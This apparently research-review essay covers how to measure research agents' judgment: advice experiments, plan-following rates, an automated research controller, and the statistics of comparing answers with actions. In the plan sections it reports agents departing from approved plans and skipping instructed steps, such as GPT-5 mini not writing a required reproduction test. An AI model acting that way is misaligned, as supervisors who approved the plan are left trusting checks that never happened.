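*Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (Koyluoglu, 2026) used a similar arrangement to improve a commercial agent that answers financial research questions. An adviser with 8 billion parameters raised the agent's score on 220 questions from 52.9% to 56.6% and its cost per question from $0.93 to $1.14. A high-effort version of the same agent scored 56.0% at $1.81 per question. Koyluoglu works for Samaya, the company that makes the agent.

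Another of Koyluoglu's experiments shows that advice can be useful without being evidence of judgment. In a simulated online shop, an agent often failed to select the size or colour the customer had asked for. A general reminder to click every required option didn't help, but naming the exact button, such as the one for size "x-large", raised the agent's score by 8.9 points out of 100. The customer's request already stated the size, and a simple text-matching rule could extract it every time, so the adviser had mostly repeated a fact the agent overlooked.

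Which advice helps also depends on the model that receives it. In *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (2026), one of two models benefited most from advice about what to search for, while the other gained more from advice to answer with the evidence it already had. Scoring advice by its effect therefore measures both the adviser's judgment and how well the adviser suits the model it advises.

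Hindsight can exaggerate how much good advice could achieve. Koyluoglu had an agent write database queries under nine strategies and picked the best result for each question, which suggested a gain of 20.1 percentage points. When the agent reran each question with its winning strategy, the gain was 11.3 points, so nearly half of the apparent benefit had come from luck.

### The TASTE-BENCH advice experiment

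Pan and colleagues tested whether better answers to TASTE-BENCH questions would help an agent finish its work. They used their student, a version of Qwen3.6-27B trained on half of the software questions, and 41 tasks outside that half. These tasks contained 98 of the benchmark's forks, and the student chose the better direction at 77 of them.

They turned each choice into a note that described the situation, a route to avoid and a route to take. An ordinary copy of Qwen3.6-27B read the notes before attempting the tasks. Without notes, it completed 14.6% of the tasks. With the student's notes it completed 33.7%, and with notes that were correct at every fork, 39.0%.

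The gain from correct notes, from 6 tasks to 16, is too large to put down to chance. The result with the student's notes is less clear. The 33.7% rate doesn't correspond to a whole number of the 41 tasks, so it is presumably an average over several runs, but Pan and colleagues don't explain it. They report a significance test only for the correct notes.

The notes also contain much more than the student's choices. The forks came from earlier runs on the same tasks, mostly by stronger models, and GPT-5.6 Sol had written both options after reading how those runs ended. One note concerned a project adding support for several ways of storing security keys. The losing route left an existing test unchanged, although that test expected the name of one particular kind of storage. The winning route made the test neutral between kinds of storage. Even if the note recommends the wrong route, an executor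 that reads it learns that the test matters, and noticing this may be the hardest part of the problem.

Every set of notes also began with an instruction to run the relevant tests, look at the output and fix any failures before submitting. Pan and colleagues describe this instruction as part of the advice, so the executor without notes apparently didn't get it. Some of the improvement could therefore come from more careful checking.

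Testing random or deliberately wrong notes would separate these effects from the student's judgment, but Pan and colleagues report no such control, and their figures can't replace one. The student was right at 79% of forks, and its notes led to a success rate 5.3 points below that of fully correct notes. If success rises linearly with the share of notes that are right, notes written by coin toss would produce about 27% success, nearly double the rate without notes. However, 5.3 points is only about two tasks, and if the true gap were twice as large, coin-toss notes would do no better than none.

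The most useful comparison would be with notes from the untrained model. Under the rule used to produce the student's notes, the untrained model picks the better direction on 53% of all the software questions, and the student does so on 74%. If the untrained model's notes helped nearly as much as the student's, most of the gain would come from pointing out the decisions and insisting on tests.

*How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) includes a control of this kind. On simulated retail tasks, agents with a fixed plan succeeded 7.2 percentage points more often than agents with a shuffled version of it, with a 90% interval from 1.2 to 13.4. The content of a plan can therefore help beyond the effect of extra text. A plan can also do harm. When Liu and colleagues changed the standard plan for fixing bugs, even adding sensible steps, such as running the existing tests at the start, could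 lower the success rate if the steps didn't fit the way the model normally worked.

The advice experiment shows that a model's choices can be valuable when another agent does the work, provided somebody has already found the decisions and written the options. It doesn't show whether the student would make better decisions in its own runs. Letting the student do the same 41 tasks without notes would test that directly.

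### Plans that someone approves before work starts

A plan is useful to a supervisor even if the agent later departs from it, because reading it can expose a misunderstood goal or an experiment that exceeds the budget. But approving a plan controls the work only if the agent follows it. Oota and colleagues measured how often a generic agent, which can see its plan but chooses one action at a time, follows that plan.

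The agent first chose one of four planning modes. It could write a fixed list of steps, revise the remaining steps as it went, divide the task into subgoals for separate workers, or try several alternative plans. On three of the four benchmarks, the agents followed the order of their plans in 22–45% of runs, with one exception at 12%. Departing from a plan isn't necessarily a mistake, since an agent may learn along the way that a step is unnecessary.

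Oota and colleagues then built an executor for each mode, so that the form of the plan determined how the work proceeded. The table shows the share of tasks that one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, completed on ALFWorld (household tasks) and SWE-bench Verified (software bugs).

| How the model worked | ALFWorld | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Generic agent, no declared plan | 44% | 38% |
| Generic agent with its declared plan | 48% | 36% |
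| Executor for a fixed list of steps | 56% | 37% |
| Executor that revises the remaining steps | 63% | 40% |
| Executor that divides the task into subgoals | 84% | 44% |
| Executor that tries several plans | 92% | 40% |
| Executor for the mode the model chose | 72% | 42% |

The largest improvements, from 48% to 92% and from 36% to 44%, compare the generic agent with whichever executor performed best. On ALFWorld, that executor usually tried three or four plans from the beginning and had a judge model pick the most promising attempt. The generic agent reached 53% when it had three attempts and the same judge but no declared plan, so the extra attempts explain only a small part of the gain.

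The executor for a fixed list comes closest to testing whether it helps to follow a plan as written. On ALFWorld, it scored 8 percentage points higher than the generic agent with a plan, but on SWE-bench Verified it scored only 1 point higher. Most of the larger gains therefore seem to come from what the other executors add, such as dividing up the work or trying alternatives. The comparison is rough because the model wrote a different plan for each mode.

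The models also chose modes poorly, doing no better than if the same mix of modes had been assigned to tasks at random. This is only weak evidence that they judged individual tasks badly, because matching the mode to the task would have helped little. On three of the four benchmarks, repeating the best single mode three times solved about as many tasks as trying all four modes once. A model with good judgment only needed to know which mode worked best overall, and the models usually got that wrong too.

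A supervisor therefore needs to know how the agent will use an approved plan. In the bug-fixing study by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5 mini usually didn't write a test that reproduced the bug, although its instructions included that step. A supervisor who approved the plan because of that test would often have relied on a test that was never written. Software could compare the agent's actions with the plan and pause the run when the agent skips a step, so the supervisor can decide whether the change is sensible.

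### Choices that a program carries out

An agent's answer is almost the same as its action when a program turns the answer into the next piece of work. Wang, Gan and colleagues (2026) built such a research system, BRED, in *The Between-Round Decision in Autonomous Research*. After each round of experiments, a language model called the controller reads the best solution so far and a log of earlier rounds, then fills in a form specifying what to do next.

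The controller can start a new line of work, add a new mechanism to the best solution, refine that solution or stop. It writes a goal of at most 40 words, gives its reasons and can impose up to three strict requirements. Other components find papers and propose ideas, and a coding agent carries out the experiments. The controller's choice determines what the system does, even though the controller never has to write the code or persist with a tedious job.

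In a forecasting task, the first three rounds used designs from published research and failed to beat the starting error of 0.4382. The controller concluded from the log that those designs weren't working in this setting, and set a new goal of modelling how the variables affect one another. The next round reduced the error to 0.4226. Three more rounds of additions reduced it to 0.4172, and the controller stopped with part of its budget unused.

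The answer and the action can still differ, because Wang and colleagues included rules that override some choices. In the last 30% of rounds, for example, the controller may only refine the best solution or stop. Before then, the rules also block a request to stop if the best solution has improved in either of the last two rounds. To measure the controller's judgment, an evaluator should score its reply before these rules change it. The goal also leaves room for interpretation, so a good goal can still lead to a bad experiment.

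This arrangement removes much of the worry about reactivity because the question is already part of the working system, so an evaluator can replay a saved question without adding an interruption. But the wording still influences the answer. BRED's instructions recommend building on the best solution by default and switching to a new line after about two rounds without progress. A controller that changes direction at the right time may be following this advice more than exercising its own judgment.

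Wang and colleagues also varied how much of the record the controller saw. The final forecasting error fell from 0.4299 with no history to 0.4244 with only the last round and 0.4172 with the full record. Accuracy on an image-classification task rose across the same settings, from 83.71% to 84.01% and 84.63%. These results are consistent with the controller using its evidence, but they appear to come from one run per setting. Without history, the system also had to restart from the original code every round, so it couldn't build on earlier improvements. All the runs used the same controller model, so they didn't test whether a model with a higher answer score would direct the research better.

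### Abilities that an agent's conduct hides

A correct answer can also matter when nobody plans to use it, because it may reveal an ability that the agent doesn't show when it works alone. Someone assessing how much research a model could automate needs to know what it could do with a little help. If a model reliably recognises a failing approach but never abandons it, a short program that asks whether the approach is failing and acts on the reply may be enough to make that ability useful. The enforced stopping rule for search agents worked this way, using judgments that the agents were already making.

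BRED shows that such a program doesn't always need to detect important decisions. BRED asks the same question after every round, which would also catch a moment the agent would have missed. An evaluator who looked only at an unaided agent could therefore underestimate what others could build from the same model.

In the advice experiment, the executor completed 10 more tasks with correct notes than it did alone, so it could write working code for tasks that it normally failed. An action score from its unaided runs would underestimate its coding ability, just as an action score can underestimate an agent's judgment when its code is bad.

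This argument holds only if the model answers correctly more often than chance and the question doesn't supply the ability it is meant to reveal. The TASTE-BENCH detours provide little evidence of hidden judgment, since GPT-5.5 did no better on them than a consistent guesser. But a wrong answer doesn't prove that the ability is missing, because different wording or more information might bring it out.

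### Plans that win too much trust

The case against relying on plans is that people may treat a convincing plan as evidence that the agent will do good work. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied this with 248 people and six everyday tasks, such as booking flights and making credit card payments. An agent wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out in a simulation. Depending on the version, people could edit the plan, step in while the agent worked, or both.

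In a study by He and colleagues, involving people could repair flawed plans and correct mistakes during the work. But it didn't make people's trust better match whether the agent had got the task right. The researchers suggest that plausible plans misled people into trusting the agent when it was wrong. In some tasks, involving people made the plan worse. The study used everyday tasks and older models, so the problem may be larger or smaller for researchers who supervise current agents.

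*Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025), a small exploratory study, offers similar evidence. Letting a model refine its plan seemed to increase people's trust without making them better at judging whether the plan was correct. Research experience doesn't fully prevent such misjudgments, since the experts in the study of project ideas also overrated the model's proposals before anyone had carried them out.

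Having another model grade the plan may not help. Oota and colleagues had a model score each ALFWorld plan from 0 to 3 without seeing the work that followed. The scores were nearly useless for predicting which tasks would succeed, and their correlation with success never exceeded 0.18. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's plans averaged 2.84 with the generic agent, which completed 48% of tasks, but 2.53 with the executor that tried several plans, which completed about 91% in the graded runs. Most plans scored close to the maximum, which limits how strong the correlation could be.

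This objection weakens the case for plans that the same agent will carry out. It also affects advice to people, who can follow a bad suggestion because it sounds good. A good answer still has value, but it shouldn't be scored by how convincing it sounds. An adviser should be tested by whether people or agents do better with its advice than with a suitable control. A supervisor who approves plans should also see how often the agent has followed its earlier plans, and what happened when it didn't.

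## Asking and observing at the same decision point: a worked comparison

The tests covered so far differ in much more than whether they score answers or actions.

| Test | Who supplied the options | Did the choice have consequences? | Who carried it out | What counted as right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TASTE-BENCH, Pan and colleagues | A model that had read how the runs ended | No | The agents in the recorded runs | The direction with the better recorded outcome |
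| Next-step test, Anthropic | The tested model | No | Nobody | A judge that had seen the ending preferred the proposal to the researcher's step |
| ResearchTrails, Gong and colleagues | The tested model | No | Nobody | Similarity to what the researchers did next |
| rTaste, Kanke | The tested model | No, every experiment ran | A separate executor | The experiment that the auditors valued most |
| Failing search tool, Zhang and colleagues | The test's designers | Only the actions did | The tested agent | Stopping when its own judgments said the tool had failed |
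| TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn | The tested model | Yes, each experiment used up budget | A fixed Coder | Reaching an expert's score with less GPU time |
| Open-ended projects, Kirgis and colleagues | The tested agent | Yes | The tested agent | The original researchers' grade for the paper |

These evaluations differ in so many ways that comparing two of their scores can't show how much it matters whether an evaluator asks an agent or observes it. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol scores about four points higher than Claude Opus 5 on TASTE-BENCH, while Claude Opus 5 has more than twice Sol's compute multiplier in TasteVal. But half of the TASTE-BENCH score comes from software questions, and Claude Opus 5 is ahead on the research questions, so these results don't show that Sol recognises good directions and then fails to take them.

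No published study appears to have scored research agents both ways from identical histories. The closest is a study of search agents by Zhang and colleagues, who compared answers and actions at the same steps. They also replayed histories and made the agent answer immediately, to show what it lost by continuing to search. After judging five results in a row useless, the three smallest models were right 15–17% of the time if they answered at that point and at most 7% if they continued.

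### An invented example with 100 decision points

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an evaluator saves a research agent's history and files at 100 decision points. Each point has two directions, and for now the evaluator knows which one is better. The evaluator starts three copies of the agent from every point:

- The first copy says which direction is better, and the evaluator then discards it.
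- The second copy carries on working without a question.
- The third copy answers the same question, then carries on working with the question and its answer still in its history.

The two copies that continue need the same tools and the same remaining budget. The evaluator also has to decide in advance what counts as taking a direction, such as starting the first experiment that only makes sense for that direction. Whoever classifies the continuations shouldn't see the answers, because knowing what the agent said could affect how they interpret an ambiguous step.

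The first two copies give these results:

| | Action right | Action wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer right | 45 | 25 | 70 |
| Answer wrong | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

The two scores come from the totals:

$$\text{answer score} = \frac{45+25}{100} = 70\%, \qquad \text{action score} = \frac{45+10}{100} = 55\%$$

The agent acted on 45 of its 70 right answers, or 64%. The third copy took the better direction at 62 decision points, so the reactivity, the increase in the action score from leaving the question in the history, was 62 − 55 = 7 points.

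The difference between 70% and 55% is probably real. If answers and actions were equally likely to be right, a split at least as uneven as 25 to 10 would happen about 2% of the time.

### What each cell can mean

At the 45 points where the answer and the action were both right, the simplest explanation is that the agent recognised the better direction and took it. Some of these will be luck, though, since an agent that tossed one coin for its answer and another for its action would get both right at about 25 points.

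A knowing-doing gap would appear in the 25 points where only the answer was right, but other explanations are possible. The agent may not have noticed that it had a decision to make, or the question may have hinted at the answer. The agent may also have answered as if a more capable agent would carry out the decision. And an undecided agent can, by chance, give one answer on the scratch copy and do the opposite in the continuation. But chance would produce about as many points where only the action was right, and there were just 10 of those, so it can't explain the difference. Asking the same question on several scratch copies would show how undecided the agent is at each point.

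Some of the 10 right actions with wrong answers will be luck, since the agent may already have been on the better course. But an agent at work can check something before it chooses, and the log will record whether it did. It may also have a good working habit that it doesn't mention when asked. Scoring only the answers would count all 10 against the agent.

At the remaining 20 points, the agent named the worse direction and then took it. The agent may be consistently mistaken, or the evaluator may be wrong about which direction is better. If there were three or more options instead of two, this cell could also include cases where the agent named one wrong direction and took another.

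The 64% figure is misleading on its own, because the agent also acted on 20 of its 30 wrong answers (67%). It departs from its answers about a third of the time whether they are right or wrong, so there is no sign that it ignores its good judgments in particular. Its answers and actions agree at 65 decision points in all, which an evaluator can calculate without knowing which directions were better.

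If software forced the agent to follow its answers, the action score would rise from 55% to 70%, because the agent would gain 25 right actions and lose 10. The change could still do more harm than good if the decisions differ in importance. Suppose a wrong action wastes 5 GPU hours at each of the 25 points and 30 at each of the 10. Forcing the agent to follow its answers would then save 125 GPU hours and waste 300.

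Deb and Krishnan make a similar point about their stock-management test, where measuring how much a knowing-doing gap hurts performance requires knowing how much a correct inference was worth. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) estimates this loss in games by comparing the payoff a model got with the payoff it could have got by acting on its belief. For a research agent, the evaluator could replay the history, make the agent follow its answer, and compare the result with the ordinary continuation.

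### What the third copy adds

A reactivity of 7 points can hide a larger number of changed actions. Suppose that leaving the question in the history corrected the action at 12 of the 25 decision points where only the answer had been right, and made it wrong at 5 of the 10 where only the action had been right. The number of correct actions would then rise from 55 to 55 + 12 − 5 = 62.

At the 12 corrected points, the agent could apparently tell which direction was better but took it only after being asked. At the other 13, it took the worse direction even after being asked. Those 13 are the example's best evidence of a failure to act, provided the third copy also gave the right answer. The third copy answers separately from the first and may have answered differently, so the evaluator should record both answers. At the 5 spoiled points, asking led the agent to take the worse direction, perhaps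 because it followed its own wrong answer.

Each copy was continued only once at each point, so this is weak evidence that the question had any effect. If it had none, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 5 would still happen about 14% of the time.

A fourth copy should get an unrelated question as a control. *Redundant Checks Before Action* (2026) found that an unrelated exchange left in the history could change an agent's first action. The effect depended on the task. In a follow-up where the agent had to open doors with keys, it never checked before acting, with or without the exchange.

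The evaluator should also ask at only one decision point in each run, because a model that can see its earlier choices may choose differently. In *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026), models made ten choices in a row between two actions, with instructions to pick each with probability one half. Gemma 4 picked one of the actions 74% of the time when it couldn't see its earlier choices and 50% when it could, because it then alternated between the two. Four of the other models did the same. Research agents don't try to follow a stated probability, but the result is still a good reason to start every continuation from a fresh copy.

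### How many runs it takes to find the better direction

In the example, the evaluator knew which direction was better. Usually someone has to try both to find out, and the results vary for the same reasons that execution is noisy.

Suppose the better direction succeeds 60% of the time and the worse one 40%. The evaluator wants a 5% significance level, meaning that two equally good directions would appear to differ only 5% of the time. The evaluator also wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the real difference. The number of runs needed for each direction is approximately

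$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.6\times0.4+0.4\times0.6)}{(0.6-0.4)^2} \approx 95$$

The values 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal-distribution values for a two-sided 5% significance level and 80% power. With them, one decision takes about 190 runs. Claude Opus 5.5's runs in TasteVal cost $282 each, so 190 complete runs would cost about $54,000, although starting from the middle of a run would be cheaper. Experiments as small as those in rTaste cost about $3 each, so 190 of them would cost less than $600.

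Most evaluators have far fewer runs than this. Pan and colleagues had an average of about five attempts at each of 517 software tasks, and each of their questions from parallel attempts relies on a single pair. In the 60/40 case, the better direction succeeds and the worse one fails in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of pairs. The reverse happens in 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%. The other 48% of pairs have matching outcomes and give no label. Among the pairs with opposite outcomes, the share with the wrong label is

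$$\frac{0.16}{0.36+0.16} \approx 31\%$$

Both problems shrink quickly as the difference between the directions grows:

| Success rates of the two directions | Runs needed for each direction | Wrong labels among pairs with opposite outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 80% and 20% | 7 | 6% |
| 70% and 30% | 21 | 16% |
| 60% and 40% | 95 | 31% |
| 55% and 45% | 389 | 40% |

Wrong labels also make answer scores and action scores look more alike. If 31% of the labels in the invented example were wrong at random, the answer score would fall from 70% to about 58% and the action score from 55% to about 52%. The measured difference would shrink from 15 points to about 6. The agreement between answers and actions would stay at 65%, since it doesn't depend on the labels.

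### How often a real outcome flips

Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026), in *Divergent Paths*, measured how often an outcome changes when an agent repeats only its last step. They used AgentClinic, a simulation in which a language model, acting as a doctor, questions a patient, orders tests and gives a diagnosis. For each of four models, they took ten runs on each of 20 cases that the model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. They then kept everything up to the diagnosis and had the model make it ten more times.

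| Model | Runs where all ten diagnoses got the same grade | Runs where between 20% and 80% of the diagnoses were right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 40% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 28% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking | 61% | 17% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 95% | 3% |

For the first three models, a sizeable minority of histories could easily have ended either way, so one diagnosis is weak evidence of the quality of the work before it. Gill and colleagues also calculated that a forecaster who knew each history's exact chance of success would rate a successful GPT-5-mini run above a failed one 89% of the time. The remaining errors come from chance in the final step, so better judgment couldn't remove them.

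GPT-5.6-Terra was much steadier, which is encouraging for tests of newer models. But its 20 cases also had mixed results, so its successes and failures must have depended mostly on how the interview went. If an evaluator paused an interview early and ran it to the end several times from that point, the outcomes could still vary a lot.

These figures can't be applied to research. Choosing cases with mixed results makes flips more common than they are across all cases, and repeating only the last step leaves out the variation that builds up over a longer continuation.

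The clinic has another problem that tests of research agents could share. When Gill and colleagues stopped the models from ordering tests, the success rate showed no confirmed drop of more than 10 percentage points in 62% to 83% of cases, depending on the model. The models could often reach the diagnosis without test results, so an evaluator who used the diagnosis to score the choice of tests would often be measuring medical knowledge instead.

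### Reducing the noise and what it costs

Pan and colleagues filter out decisions where the outcome doesn't clearly follow from the choice. Suppose that in half of the decisions the two options succeed 80% and 20% of the time, and in the other half 60% and 40%. Among pairs with opposite outcomes, about 17% of the labels would be wrong. Removing all the closer decisions would reduce this to 6%, but the score would no longer cover them.

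Close decisions can be kept if each direction is run several times. In the 60/40 case, running each direction five times and labelling the one with more successes as better reduces the share of wrong labels from 31% to 21%, excluding ties. Running each twenty times reduces it to about 8%. Twenty is far fewer than the 95 needed for the significance test, because labels only have to be right most of the time, while the test has to rule out chance for one particular decision.

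If the evaluator knows the share of wrong labels, $e$, it is possible to correct the average score:

$$\text{true score} = \frac{\text{observed score} - e}{1-2e}$$

With $e$ = 31%, the correction raises an observed score of 58% to 70%. It also magnifies chance variation, so 100 decisions labelled this badly are about as informative as 13 labelled correctly. The evaluator would also need a good estimate of $e$, which depends on success rates that take many runs to measure.

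Stopping runs early saves some compute. Gill and colleagues trained a small model to predict from a partial run whether an agent will succeed. On customer-service tasks, stopping each run once the prediction reached 90% confidence saved 20% of all steps, but 16% of the predictions for the stopped runs were wrong. The predictor also worked poorly on kinds of tasks it hadn't been trained on, so it would need training runs from research tasks before it could be used on them.

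A model can also supply labels without any new runs. Li, Huang and Yu (2026), in *RIVO*, define the value of redirecting a search agent as the average final reward from continuing in the new direction with the same history, which is the quantity repeated runs estimate. But to train the part of their system that decides when to redirect, they showed a language model the correct final answers and had it label 29,252 steps as "continue" or "reroute". This takes much less compute than running continuations, but the accuracy of the labels depends on the labelling model's judgment.

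The biggest saving comes from scoring the direction an agent takes instead of the result it gets. In the invented example, the second copy took the better direction 55% of the time and the third 62%. If the two directions succeed 60% and 40% of the time, the copies' success rates would be

$$0.55\times0.6+0.45\times0.4 = 51.0\%, \qquad 0.62\times0.6+0.38\times0.4 = 52.4\%$$

A 7-point difference in directions has become a 1.4-point difference in results. Detecting the difference in results at the same 5% significance level and 80% power would take about 20,000 continuations with the question and 20,000 without. Detecting the difference in directions would take about 770 of each, or eight at every decision point. Those continuations could also end as soon as the agent had committed to a direction, which might take minutes instead of days.

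Scoring directions still requires repeated runs or expert opinion to label which one is better. Somebody also has to classify what the agent did, which is difficult if it tries a little of both. And the score leaves out what happens afterwards, so an agent that starts retraining and gives up after ten minutes gets the same credit as one that finishes.

An evaluator could start with existing runs. Jaffe and Sherburn have hundreds of recorded runs, and have used some to test forecasts but not choices of the next experiment. The evaluator could make a scratch copy of the history up to just before an experiment, ask the same model what it would run next, and compare the reply with what it did run. This would measure the agreement between answers and actions without running new experiments.

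The rest of the comparison, the third copy and the labels, would need new runs, because each existing run continues its history in only one direction. Doing this at a reasonable number of decision points is practical only if the experiments need about as few resources as those in rTaste.
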